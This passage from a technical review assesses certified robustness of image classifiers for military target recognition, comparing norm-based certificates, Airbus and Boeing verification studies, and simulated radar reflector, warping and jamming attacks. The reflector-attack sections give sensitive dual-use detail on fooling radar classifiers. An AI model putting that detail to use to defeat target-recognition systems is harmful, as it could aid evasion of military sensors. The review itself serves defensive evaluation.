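| ℓ∞, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | 7 layers | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 7 layers | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | TinyImageNet | 7 layers | 40.1% | 28.2% | Melis and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 0.14 | CIFAR-10 | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
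| ℓ2, 0.42 | CIFAR-10 | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 0.14 | TinyImageNet | 256 million parameters | 45.5% | 35.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 0.14 | ImageNet | 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 1 | ImageNet | 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

CIFAR-10 images measure 32×32 pixels. TinyImageNet has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes.

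A larger certified radius comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The network certified at 8/255 mislabels nearly half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, while its teacher mislabels about a quarter. At that radius, 35.8% of the test images are certified, and a strong suite of attacks left 36.7% correctly labeled. The true share of images that are both correct and robust lies between those figures. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from the network, and a better certifier could add at most 0.9 percentage points.

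Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Plain training with interval bounds, a method from 2018, reaches 35.3% in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. SortNet, a specialized network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches 40.4%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several interval-based methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and concluded that performance at larger radii had stalled.

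Kaulen and colleagues also found that published scores are too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When the team chose settings on separate images instead, the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy got worse for every method they tried. Choosing settings on the test images would probably be even more misleading with a few thousand radar chips.

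Randomized smoothing reaches larger ℓ2 radii on big photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, a higher share than the two-billion-parameter network certifies at 0.14. Smoothing still takes a lot of computation because it runs the classifier many times per image. The ImageNet system in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes 10,000 noisy copies of each image, cleans each copy with a 552-million-parameter model, and classifies it with a 305-million-parameter one. Hu and colleagues argue that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% rules smoothing out for security-critical uses. That seems too strict for target recognition, where the classifier probably makes ordinary errors far more often than once in a thousand images.

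### What limits the radius as images grow

Time and memory are the first limits on complete certifiers, sometimes even for very small problems. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on digit classifiers with 166,406 parameters, using a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The program worked at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the training radius, but at 0.15 it ran out of memory on both networks tested. A tighter method, which bounds all pairs of neurons jointly, took an average of 329 minutes per digit on a network with one hidden layer. Trying faster methods first cut the average to 45 minutes.

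Lipschitz certificates avoid this drawback, but they restrict the choice of network. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard attention layer, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Certified training also needs a lot of data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 results in the table also used computer-generated photographs as extra training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the larger MSTAR training set has 3,671.

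The norm itself causes another difficulty. Since the ℓ2 norm of a change can be √*n* times its ℓ∞ norm, where *n* is the number of values in the image, an ℓ2 certificate of radius *R* guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only *R*/√*n*. For *R* = 0.5, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is:

- 2.3/255 for a 32×32 color photograph (3,072 values)
- 1.0/255 for a 128×128 radar chip (16,384 values)
- 0.33/255 for a 224×224 color photograph (150,528 values), or a third of one brightness step.

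This problem affects smoothing certificates most because their natural norm is ℓ2. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the ℓ∞ radii that smoothing can certify as inherently small for theoretical reasons.

The drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet reflects the larger number of classes as well as the larger images. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. With the 512-million-parameter design, Hu and colleagues certified 55.2% of CIFAR-100 images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images. Having only ten classes is an advantage for a problem like MSTAR, although its classes look much more alike than CIFAR-10's cats and trucks do.

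### The Airbus and Boeing classifiers

None of these benchmarks consists of radar or infrared images. Two studies of aircraft systems come closer to target recognition because their classifiers sort camera images of vehicles, aircraft and people.

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used Marabou to check an Airbus prototype classifier meant to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. Its designers cropped 224×224 gray-scale images, each centered on one object, from taxiing videos and shrank them to 32×32. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classifies each image as "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" or "negative" (no object). It labeled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly, and the team tried to certify those 1,145.

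The tests covered three kinds of image change. Noise may alter each pixel independently by up to ε, which is the usual ℓ∞ set. A brightness change adds the same number, between −β and β, to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies every pixel's difference from a fixed mean by the same number, between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Marabou accepts a lower and an upper limit for each input, which suits noise but not brightness or contrast. To handle brightness, the team put a layer in front of the network with one new neuron, whose value is added to every pixel. The pixels stay fixed and only the new neuron varies. A similar layer handles contrast, but the team had to build a separate one for each image because the pixel values become part of its weights.

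The team also settled about 60% of the questions without running Marabou, because the sets are nested. A proof at one radius holds at all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at all larger ones.

| Change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
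| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The noise and brightness rows cover the 1,097 images that Marabou finished within 80 hours each. The contrast rows cover all 1,145.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Much of that difference comes from the sizes of the perturbation sets. A brightness change varies one number, while noise varies 1,024 independently, and the noise set for ε = 0.05 includes every brightness shift of up to 0.05. Any network will therefore look more robust on the smaller brightness set. The more useful finding for target recognition is that a certifier can prove robustness to a large change if one or two numbers describe it.

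The Boeing study shows how hard it is to certify classifiers on larger images. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used Venus, a complete certifier that converts the robustness question into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables and passes them to a commercial solver. Boeing's classifier takes 255×255 color images and has about 100,000 neurons, with two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and two fully connected layers. Boeing trained it only on vehicles and people and set a confidence threshold for each, so that it would report anything else, such as an airplane, as a novel object. Its overall error rate was 30%.

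Venus at first ran out of memory or time just writing down the constraints. The team rewrote that step to exploit the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the layer before. They then tested 20 correctly classified images, with a limit of two hours per image:

| ℓ∞ radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
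| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the pixels run from 0 to 1, these proofs have almost no practical value. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.0039, so a radius of 0.0001 or 0.001 is too small to include any 8-bit image other than the original. At 0.01, which allows each pixel to change by up to two steps, Venus proved nothing and found changes that fooled the network for half the images. In one case, the network classified a vehicle as a novel object.

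Much of the difficulty comes from size. The same team checked a second Boeing network, which predicts collisions during landing from eight numbers, and Venus resolved every query in less than a second. Training probably matters too, since neither study describes certified training for its image classifier. Neither study covers infrared images or a classifier that distinguishes one military vehicle from another, so both are only a rough guide to what a certifier could prove for a target classifier.

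### Decibels, degrees and reflectance

Converting an ℓ∞ radius to physical units requires knowing how the system turns sensor readings into pixel values. If a pixel scale from 0 to 1 covers a physical span *S* evenly, a radius ε corresponds to a change of ε × *S*. The table assumes that a radar image spans 60 decibels, an infrared image spans 30 °C of apparent temperature, and a visible image spans reflectances from 0 to 100% under constant light.

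| ℓ∞ radius | Radar | Infrared | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.24 dB | 0.12 °C | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2/255 | 0.47 dB | 0.24 °C | 0.8 percentage points |
| 8/255 | 1.9 dB | 0.94 °C | 3.1 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 3.0 dB | 1.5 °C | 5.0 percentage points |

These are the sizes the radii would have on a target chip. They do not mean that a target classifier would reach the certified accuracies measured on photographs.

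In the radar case, 1.9 dB is a 24% rise in echo magnitude, since 10^(1.9/20) ≈ 1.24. The size of a perturbation in decibels depends as much on the scaling as on the radius. Goodwin and colleagues rescale their decibel values to run from about −1 to 1, a scale twice as wide, so on the same 60 dB span a radius of 8/255 would be only 0.94 dB. If a system stretches the contrast of each chip separately, as Shaya's does, the same radius corresponds to a different number of decibels on each chip.

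A change of 1.9 dB is small compared with the natural variation in radar images. Rough ground looks grainy on radar because echoes from many small surfaces reinforce or cancel one another, an effect called speckle. In the standard model, the echo power in each pixel follows an exponential distribution. If the radar images the same field twice, from angles different enough to make the speckle independent, the chance that a given pixel changes by less than 1.9 dB is about 21%. A certificate at 8/255 covers only images in which every pixel stays within that limit, so it almost certainly would not cover the second image, even if the vehicle were unchanged.

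A radius of 8/255 is similarly small in infrared images. If a hull warms by 5 °C between morning and noon, its pixel values change by 0.17 on the 30 °C scale, more than five times that radius. Many thermal cameras also adjust their temperature span to the scene. With a span of 10 °C, the same radius would correspond to about 0.3 °C.

For visible light recorded on a linear scale, a radius of 8/255 (3.1 percentage points) would let a paint that reflects 10% of the light vary between about 7% and 13%, a slight change of shade that is much smaller than the difference between olive and sand. Most photographs instead use a curve that gives more of the brightness steps to dark tones. With a typical curve (an exponent of 2.2), the same radius allows about 2 percentage points at a reflectance of 10% and about 5 at 50%. Changes in lighting can exceed the radius even when the paint stays the same. On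 the linear scale, halving the illumination on a surface with a pixel value of 0.2 lowers that value by 0.1, about three times the radius.

An ℓ2 radius has no single physical equivalent, because an opponent can concentrate the change or spread it out. On a 128×128 radar chip with the same 60 dB scale, a radius of 0.5 covers any one of these:

- a change of 30 dB in one pixel
- a change of 10 dB in each of nine pixels
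- a change of 0.23 dB in every pixel.

Neither this certificate nor an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers a moderate change to the whole vehicle.

### The ceiling set by class separation

Better training and faster certifiers may enlarge certified radii, but only up to a limit set by the distance between images of different classes. Suppose a chip *a* of a T-72 and a chip *b* of a BMP-2 lie a distance *d* apart, and a classifier labels both correctly. The classifier cannot be robust at both with a radius of *d*/2 or more, because the average of the two chips, (*a* + *b*)/2, lies exactly *d*/2 from each and would have to be labeled both "T-72" and "BMP-2".

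So no classifier can be right at both chips with radii of *d*/2 or more. The two radii must add up to less than *d*, which means a larger radius at one chip lowers the maximum possible at the other. This limit follows from the definition of robustness alone, so it applies to every network, every training method and both norms.

An engineer can estimate the upper limit on certified radii for a data set without a network, by halving the distance from each chip to the nearest chip of another class. This estimate can be too high, because chips not yet collected may lie closer.

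Speckle makes this estimate even more optimistic for radar chips. Under the same model and 60 dB scale, independent speckle alone puts two 128×128 chips of bare ground about 17 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Half that distance suggests a ceiling of more than 8, but almost all of the distance comes from speckle, which is unrelated to the class. A fairer test is to paste the BMP-2's pixels over the T-72 in the first chip and compare the two versions, so that the backgrounds are identical. If the vehicle covers 300 pixels and the two versions typically differ by 0.1 (6 dB) in each, then *d* = 0.1 × √300 ≈ 1.7 and the ceiling is about 0.87. For a vehicle that covers only 20 pixels, the ceiling is about 0.22.

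Lower resolution brings classes closer together. Suppose a system shrinks two images by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels into one. The difference between the images at each new pixel is the average of four old differences. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the sum of squared differences falls to a quarter or less, and the ℓ2 distance falls to half or less. The ℓ∞ distance cannot rise. If Airbus's designers averaged pixels when they shrank their images from 224×224 to 32×32, the ℓ2 distance between any two images fell to a seventh or less.

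Averaging also shrinks an opponent's change to the image, but often by less. A broad coat of paint changes neighboring pixels by similar amounts, so averaging cuts its ℓ2 norm roughly in half and leaves its ℓ∞ norm almost unchanged. The details that distinguish two vehicles, such as a gun barrel or the gaps between the wheels, are often only a pixel or two wide, and averaging may remove them almost completely. The classes then move closer together relative to the changes an opponent can make.

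A classifier can be certified correct at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on two chips from different classes only if the chips differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel. Ordinary photographs of different things nearly always do, so this limit does not explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Radar chips usually do too, since 16/255 is only 3.8 dB on the 60 dB scale. On the infrared scale, 16/255 is 1.9 °C. Two distant vehicles that each appear as a blurred patch a few pixels wide may not differ by that much in any pixel, in which case no classifier can be certified correct on both at this radius.

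## Radar targets with added reflectors

One small metal reflector can change a radar chip by more than nearly all certified radii reported so far, even though almost all of the change falls in fewer than 1% of the pixels. The reflector adds an echo to those the radar collects along its flight path, and image formation turns that echo into a bright point or line. An opponent on the ground cannot choose pixel values one at a time.

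### How a reflector becomes a change in the image

The attributed scattering center model predicts what that point or line will look like. It treats the echo from a scene as the sum of echoes from separate scatterers and describes each scatterer with seven numbers. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, write the echo of one scatterer at radar frequency *f* and viewing angle φ as

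E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp(−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ).

Here f_c is the radar's center frequency, c is the speed of light, j is the square root of −1, and sinc(z) is sin(z)/z. The seven parameters have these roles:

- *A* is the strength of the echo.
- *x* and *y* give the position, which sets the phase through the round-trip distance.
- α describes how the strength varies with frequency. It is 1 for a corner made of flat plates and 0 for a sphere.
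- *L* and φ̄ are the length and orientation of a long scatterer, such as an edge, which returns most when the radar sees it side-on.
- γ describes how the echo of a compact scatterer varies with angle.

To turn the formula into an image, a program evaluates it over a grid of frequencies and angles, resamples the values onto a rectangular grid, tapers the edges and applies an inverse Fourier transform. For MSTAR, Peng and colleagues use 85 frequencies and 85 angles and pad the result to 128×128. Because the radar covers only a limited band of frequencies and angles, the image of even a point-like reflector spreads over several pixels, with faint sidelobes around it.

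Some parameters, such as α, hardly matter. MSTAR's radar has a center frequency of 9.6 GHz and a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz, so *f* varies by only about 3% on either side of the center, and the term with α stays almost constant. When Peng and colleagues changed α after designing their attacks, the attacks fooled the classifier on the same share of images.

Image formation is linear, so the complex image of a vehicle with a reflector is the sum of the vehicle's complex image and the reflector's. The combined magnitude in each pixel depends on the phase difference between the two echoes. If the vehicle's echo has magnitude 0.5 and the reflector's has magnitude 0.3, the combined magnitude can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Peng and colleagues add the reflector's magnitude directly to the chip, which is exact only where the two echoes are in phase.

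### Large changes with few parameters

Peng and colleagues measured the changes that their simulated scatterers made to 88×88 chips with pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

| Scatterers | Parameters | Average ℓ2 size | Pixels holding 99% of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.87 | 50 |
| 2 | 14 | 3.28 | 79 |
| 3 | 21 | 3.58 | 96 |

A chip of that size has 7,744 pixels. Spreading an ℓ2 change of 2.87 over 50 of them gives a typical change of about 0.4 per pixel, roughly 13 times an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Among the ℓ2 results for photographs, only the radius of 3 that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet is larger than 2.87.

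A norm ball large enough to contain these changes would be too large to certify. A classifier can be certified correct at a radius of 2.87 on chips of two different vehicles only if the chips are more than 5.74 apart. If the backgrounds match and the vehicles cover 300 pixels, the vehicle pixels would typically have to differ by about a third of the full brightness scale. Most vehicle pixels in a radar image are much too dim to differ by that much.

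The set of changes that reflectors can make also differs in shape from a norm ball. If one image has a reflector at the front of a tank and another has the same reflector at the back, their average shows two half-strength reflectors, which no single reflector can produce. A norm ball contains the average of any two images in it, so a ball that covers both reflector positions also covers many images that the opponent cannot create.

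Contrast scaling can spread the change further. If the software divides each chip by its brightest pixel, a reflector brighter than the vehicle dims every other pixel. Peng and colleagues avoid this by capping the reflector's peak at 1, the brightness of the strongest vehicle return. A real opponent could exceed that cap with a larger reflector, since doubling the side of a corner reflector quadruples the magnitude of its echo, an increase of 12 decibels.

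### Simulated attacks

Peng and colleagues' attack, SMGAA, uses gradients backpropagated through the simulated image formation to search for scatterer parameters that increase the classifier's error. They tested it on eight networks with 1,000 MSTAR chips that all eight had classified correctly. On average, one scatterer fooled the networks on 53.7% of chips, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. The rate for one scatterer ranged from 39.5% to 67.3% across the networks.

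Their defense experiment is more informative about certificates. They trained AConvNet, a small network designed for radar chips, in three ways and compared its accuracy under several attacks. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps while keeping the change to each pixel within an ℓ∞ limit, here 4/255.

| Training | No attack | 1 scatterer | 2 scatterers | 3 scatterers | PGD |
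|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 39.6% | 17.6% | 8.1% | 41.9% |
| On PGD examples | 96.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% | 10.9% | 86.5% |
| On scatterer examples | 97.4% | 80.8% | 62.5% | 46.3% | 13.4% |

Training on PGD examples more than doubled accuracy against PGD but made almost no difference against scatterers. Training on scatterers made the network more robust to scatterers but much weaker against PGD. These results come from attacks, not certificates, but they are good evidence that robustness inside a small norm ball does not carry over to reflectors. Norm-based tests are still common. *ARMOR* (2026), which describes a combined network and hardware design for radar target recognition, defines adversarial robustness as accuracy against PGD within a stated limit.

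SMGAA allows scatterers in the vehicle's shadow, where a reflector would return little energy because the radar pulse barely reaches it. Ye and colleagues designed the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) to keep scatterers on the vehicle, by adding a score to the optimization that pulls each one back when it strays. They tested OTSA on nine classifiers with 100 chips. It succeeded considerably more often than SMGAA once they had removed every scatterer that landed off the vehicle.

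Both attacks design a separate set of scatterers for each image, which assumes the opponent knows the radar's viewing angle in advance. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption. They simulated corner reflectors made of three plates, including all 15 paths by which a pulse can bounce off one, two or three plates. They then passed the echoes through a simulated radar and image processor. A genetic algorithm searched for one fixed arrangement of reflectors that would fool the classifier from as many directions as possible.

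AConvNet mislabeled an average of 40.7% of the chips it had previously labeled correctly when three reflectors were added, 69.1% with four, and 82.2% with eight. When Lemeire and colleagues assumed that the opponent knew the exact viewing angle, the rate was 99.2% with a single reflector, though they tested it on the same images they had used to design it.

Four reflectors placed at random, with one facing each quarter, fooled the classifier only 7.4% of the time. Testing with randomly placed reflectors would therefore have found about a ninth of the failures that a deliberate search did. A certificate over the right set of inputs would rule out failures from both random and deliberately chosen placements, which is the main reason to want one.

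The simulation doesn't model echoes that bounce between the hull and a reflector, or parts of the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector. MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume a reflector's brightness. They set the peak of a 30-centimeter reflector to half the average brightness of the vehicles' strongest returns. They also assume the reflectors are placed exactly, and the arrangement stops being optimal if the vehicle moves relative to them.

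Such attacks have all been simulations, though papers in this field often call them "physical". Lemeire and colleagues state that the literature contains no validated flight test, and the Chinese survey *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述* (roughly, "a review of adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition") describes existing attacks as digital or "pseudo-physical". The success rates above are therefore estimates from models. The lack of published tests is weak evidence that reflectors would fail, because a military that had flown such a test might well keep the results secret.

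### Warping and jamming

Two attacks from 2026 alter the radar image without adding reflectors. One of them, *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), lays a 3×3 grid over the image, moves the nine control points slightly and stretches the image smoothly to follow them. The center point, on the vehicle, has a smaller movement limit than the eight points in the background. Each point has two coordinates, so eighteen numbers describe the attack. It fooled eight networks 78.62% of the time on average.

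A small warp can produce a large change as measured by a norm. Moving one white pixel onto a black one gives an ℓ2 change of √2, because one pixel falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise figure of 30.09 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.031 per pixel. On a 128×128 chip, that would be an ℓ2 distance of about 4.

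Zhang and colleagues also tested defenses on one network, ResNet. Randomized smoothing lowered the attack's success rate only from 81.73% to 79.65%, while training on PGD examples lowered it to 62.95%. The warp exists only in the digital image. Zhang and colleagues call a physical version challenging, but suggest that deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends false echoes to the radar, may make one possible.

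The other attack is a patch that darkens part of the image. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) subtract an optimized pattern from the pixels of a ship. In 100 test images, the share of ships the detector missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. They envision a jammer producing the pattern but tested only digital images. To darken a pixel, the jamming signal would have to arrive nearly opposite in phase to the ship's echo, which requires much finer control than adding noise.

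This attack also targets the detector and not the classifier, so a certificate for the classifier offers no protection against it.

### Randomized smoothing on MSTAR chips

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a certifiable defense against reflectors. It compares ordinary randomized smoothing, in which the classifier voted on 100 noisy copies of each chip, with a new defense that replaces those copies with computer-generated views of the vehicle. The test set had 50 chips, each 128×128 pixels, from each of ten MSTAR classes.

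| Attack | No defense | Smoothing, σ = 0.002 | Smoothing, σ = 0.01 | Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | 99.45% | 28.91% | 20.00% | 94.72% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04% | 59.63% | 24.06% | 20.36% | 95.45% |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.91% | 20.55% | 94.18% |
| OTSA, 1 scatterer | 59.19% | 62.91% | 14.18% | 17.36% | 90.90% |
| OTSA, 2 scatterers | 33.54% | 33.82% | 9.09% | 16.55% | 88.00% |
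| OTSA, 3 scatterers | 30.51% | 27.64% | 7.09% | 16.18% | 85.63% |
| SMGAA, 1 scatterer | 53.94% | 60.27% | 12.18% | 17.82% | 91.63% |

Smoothing at σ = 0.002 preserved accuracy on unaltered chips but barely helped against scatterers. At σ = 0.01, it cut accuracy on unaltered chips to 28.91%. At σ = 0.02, the results hardly depended on the attack, but this is not useful robustness because accuracy was only about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

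Smoothing may still work on radar chips despite the collapse at σ = 0.01. Engineers normally train a network with added noise before smoothing it, so that it learns to recognize vehicles in noisy images. Brignac and colleagues describe their classifier as pretrained and mention no such training. They also don't state the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.01 is about 2.5 gray levels in an 8-bit image, which is surprisingly little noise to cause such a collapse.

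Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the scale is part of the explanation. They altered chips scaled from 0 to 1 with an attack that makes the smallest change needed to fool a network, then added noise with σ = 0.01. Their eight networks, for which they also mention no noise training, labeled an average of 80.7% of the resulting chips correctly. The chips were easier because all the networks had classified the originals correctly, but the gap between 80.7% and 28.91% is large.

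Some of the other figures are also hard to interpret. Noise of σ = 0.002 should change few labels, yet it apparently raised accuracy on unaltered chips from 90.00% to 99.45%, and Brignac and colleagues do not explain why. The percentages also don't fit a test set of 500 chips, where every score would be a multiple of 0.2 points. The 99.45% fits 547 chips out of 550. The undefended scores under attack fit a total of 495, which is 90% of 550, so that column may count only chips that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. If all scores were calculated out of 550, smoothing's gain against OTSA would be about 10 points with one scatterer, roughly the same as the unexplained gain without an attack, and almost zero with three.

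### What smoothing could have certified

Brignac and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified radii. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the smoothing formula limits those radii to about 3.81σ. At σ = 0.002 the limit is

3.81 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0076.

The study used 100 copies, so the lower limit on the winning share can be at most 0.933 and the radius at most about 0.003.

At the lowest strength in the study, the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel of a 128×128 chip by 0.001. This change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.001 × 128 = 0.128, about 17 times the larger limit, so no certificate at σ = 0.002 could have covered it. The comparison holds for any pixel scale because the noise and the attack use the same units.

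Certifying against added reflectors would require far stronger noise. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 2.87, the average size of Peng and colleagues' one-scatterer changes, σ must be at least 2.87/3.81 ≈ 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues' classifier still labeled 44% of photographs correctly at σ = 1, but the objects in those photographs cover many more pixels than a vehicle does in a radar chip. Training on noisy chips would probably improve on the 28.91%, but it seems unlikely to make a classifier useful at σ = 0.75.

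### A defense that generates new views

Brignac and colleagues trained an image generator to take a chip and its viewing angles, build an internal three-dimensional representation and produce a chip of the same vehicle from another angle. For each incoming chip, the generator produces views from randomly chosen angles, the classifier labels each one, and the most common label becomes the prediction. With ten views, accuracy against three OTSA scatterers was 85.63%, compared with 30.51% for the undefended classifier.

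The method takes a vote over generated views of the chip, much as randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, but smoothing's proof doesn't apply to it. The proof requires the noisy copies to shift by exactly as much as the input does, which no longer holds when the altered chip passes through a generator first. Nobody has bounded how much a reflector can change the generated views, so even a unanimous vote gives no certified radius.

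A proof would need a limit, *t*, on how much any allowed reflector could change the probability of any set of generated views. The winning label's share could then fall by at most *t* and a rival's could rise by at most *t*, so the winning label would stay the same whenever it led by more than 2*t*. Calculating a useful *t* for a large image generator would be very difficult.

The high scores are encouraging, but the attacks in the study may also have been too easy, because they were designed without knowledge of the defense. Brignac and colleagues leave attacks designed to survive the generator to future work. The generator learned from vehicle images and has to reconstruct the vehicle from the altered chip. A suitable reflector might therefore make it produce convincing views of the wrong vehicle, and every vote would then go to the same wrong label.

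### Certifying scatterer parameters

Certifying the reflector's parameters instead of the pixels is more promising. No one appears to have published such a certificate for radar. The simplest case resembles the brightness test that Elboher and colleagues ran on Airbus's classifier.

If the reflector's position is fixed and magnitudes add, the altered chip is *x* + *A*·*s*, where *x* is the original chip, *A* is the reflector's strength, and *s* is the image of a reflector of unit strength. A layer with one new neuron can represent *A*, so existing certifiers could check every strength up to a stated limit.

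A reflector's position is harder to certify because it enters the model through a phase that changes rapidly as the reflector moves. A certifier would have to divide the possible positions into small cells and bound the image change in each. If the vehicle covers 300 pixels and each cell is a tenth of a pixel wide, there are 30,000 cells for one reflector and about 4.5 trillion combinations for three identical reflectors. Branch-and-bound could check many combinations together, but a proof looks much more practical for one reflector than for three.

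Smoothing over parameters is also difficult to apply to added reflectors. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) cites several smoothing certificates for image transformations, including TSS and DeformRS. This kind of smoothing suits transformations such as sideways shifts, because a random shift after the opponent's shift is another shift. Reflectors don't combine this way, because the defender receives a chip that already contains the reflector and cannot randomly move the reflector without knowing which bright point it is.

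A certifier checking an incoming chip has to consider every chip that would result from removing a reflector, because the incoming chip may already contain an added one. Adding reflectors works in only one direction, whereas distance in a norm is the same in both. Removal is easier to model with complex images, since removing an echo is the same as adding one of equal strength and opposite phase. A chip that stores only magnitudes lacks the phase information needed for this.

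### Certifying the received signal

Another option is to place the perturbation set around the received signal. Goodwin and colleagues trained networks on signals altered with the fast gradient sign method before image formation. Their data came from 715 simulated objects in four shapes (cylinders, cones, domed cylinders and hourglasses), with 1,000 images of each. The best version also trained the network to give similar objects similar internal features. The average size of the smallest change that fooled the network rose from 2.01% to 2.24% of the image's ℓ2 norm, with reported uncertainties of 0.11 and 0.26 points, so the gain may be due to chance. An attack program found those changes, so their sizes are not certified radii.

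Goodwin and colleagues warn that their signal changes may not match any physical feature that an opponent could add. Using an ℓ2 ball around the signal would not solve this. Apart from resampling and tapering, the Fourier transform from signal to image preserves ℓ2 distances up to a fixed scale, so the ball becomes an ℓ2 ball of complex images.

An ℓ∞ limit on the signal suits reflectors better. A point-like reflector adds an echo of nearly constant magnitude to every sample, so a limit equal to that magnitude covers the reflector wherever it is. But the limit also covers every other pattern of changes up to that size, including many that no reflector could produce, and the classifier's output would have to stay the same under all of them.

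The proof would also have to include the steps between signal and chip. Forming the complex image is linear and easy to bound. Converting magnitudes to decibels is harder to bound because a tiny change can take a faint pixel to zero magnitude, which is minus infinity in decibels, so the system would need a fixed lower limit on pixel values. Proofs often start after such steps. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), for example, applies Marabou to two neural networks but not to the data processing before them.

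Either kind of certificate would need limits on the number and strength of the reflectors, based on what an opponent could plausibly mount on a vehicle. It would also need an allowance for errors in the scattering model, such as those caused by echoes that bounce between the hull and a reflector. Engineers could estimate that allowance by imaging real vehicles with reflectors attached and comparing the images with the model's predictions.

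## Adversarial patches and the certificates made for them

An adversarial patch is the closest equivalent in visible and infrared images to a bolted-on reflector. It changes a small area of the image drastically and leaves the rest unchanged. Norm certificates are poorly suited to such changes, so researchers have built certificates for a different perturbation set, which restricts where an opponent may alter the image but not by how much.

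### Why a norm radius misses a patch

A 32×32 patch on a 224×224 color photograph covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or 2% of the image. Each pixel holds three values, so the patch sets 3,072 numbers. Changing each of them by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 and an ℓ2 distance of

0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7.

Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 3. To reach a radius of 27.7 with the same 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing would need noise with σ of about 7.3, more than seven times the range from black to white. In the ℓ∞ norm, the patch is about 16 times as large as a radius of 8/255.

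A ball large enough to include the patched image would mostly contain changes that no sticker could make, such as shifting every value in the photograph by 0.07. The ℓ0 norm suits patches better because it counts how many values change and ignores by how much. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) describe patch attacks as a special case of an ℓ0 limit in which the changed pixels must also be grouped together.

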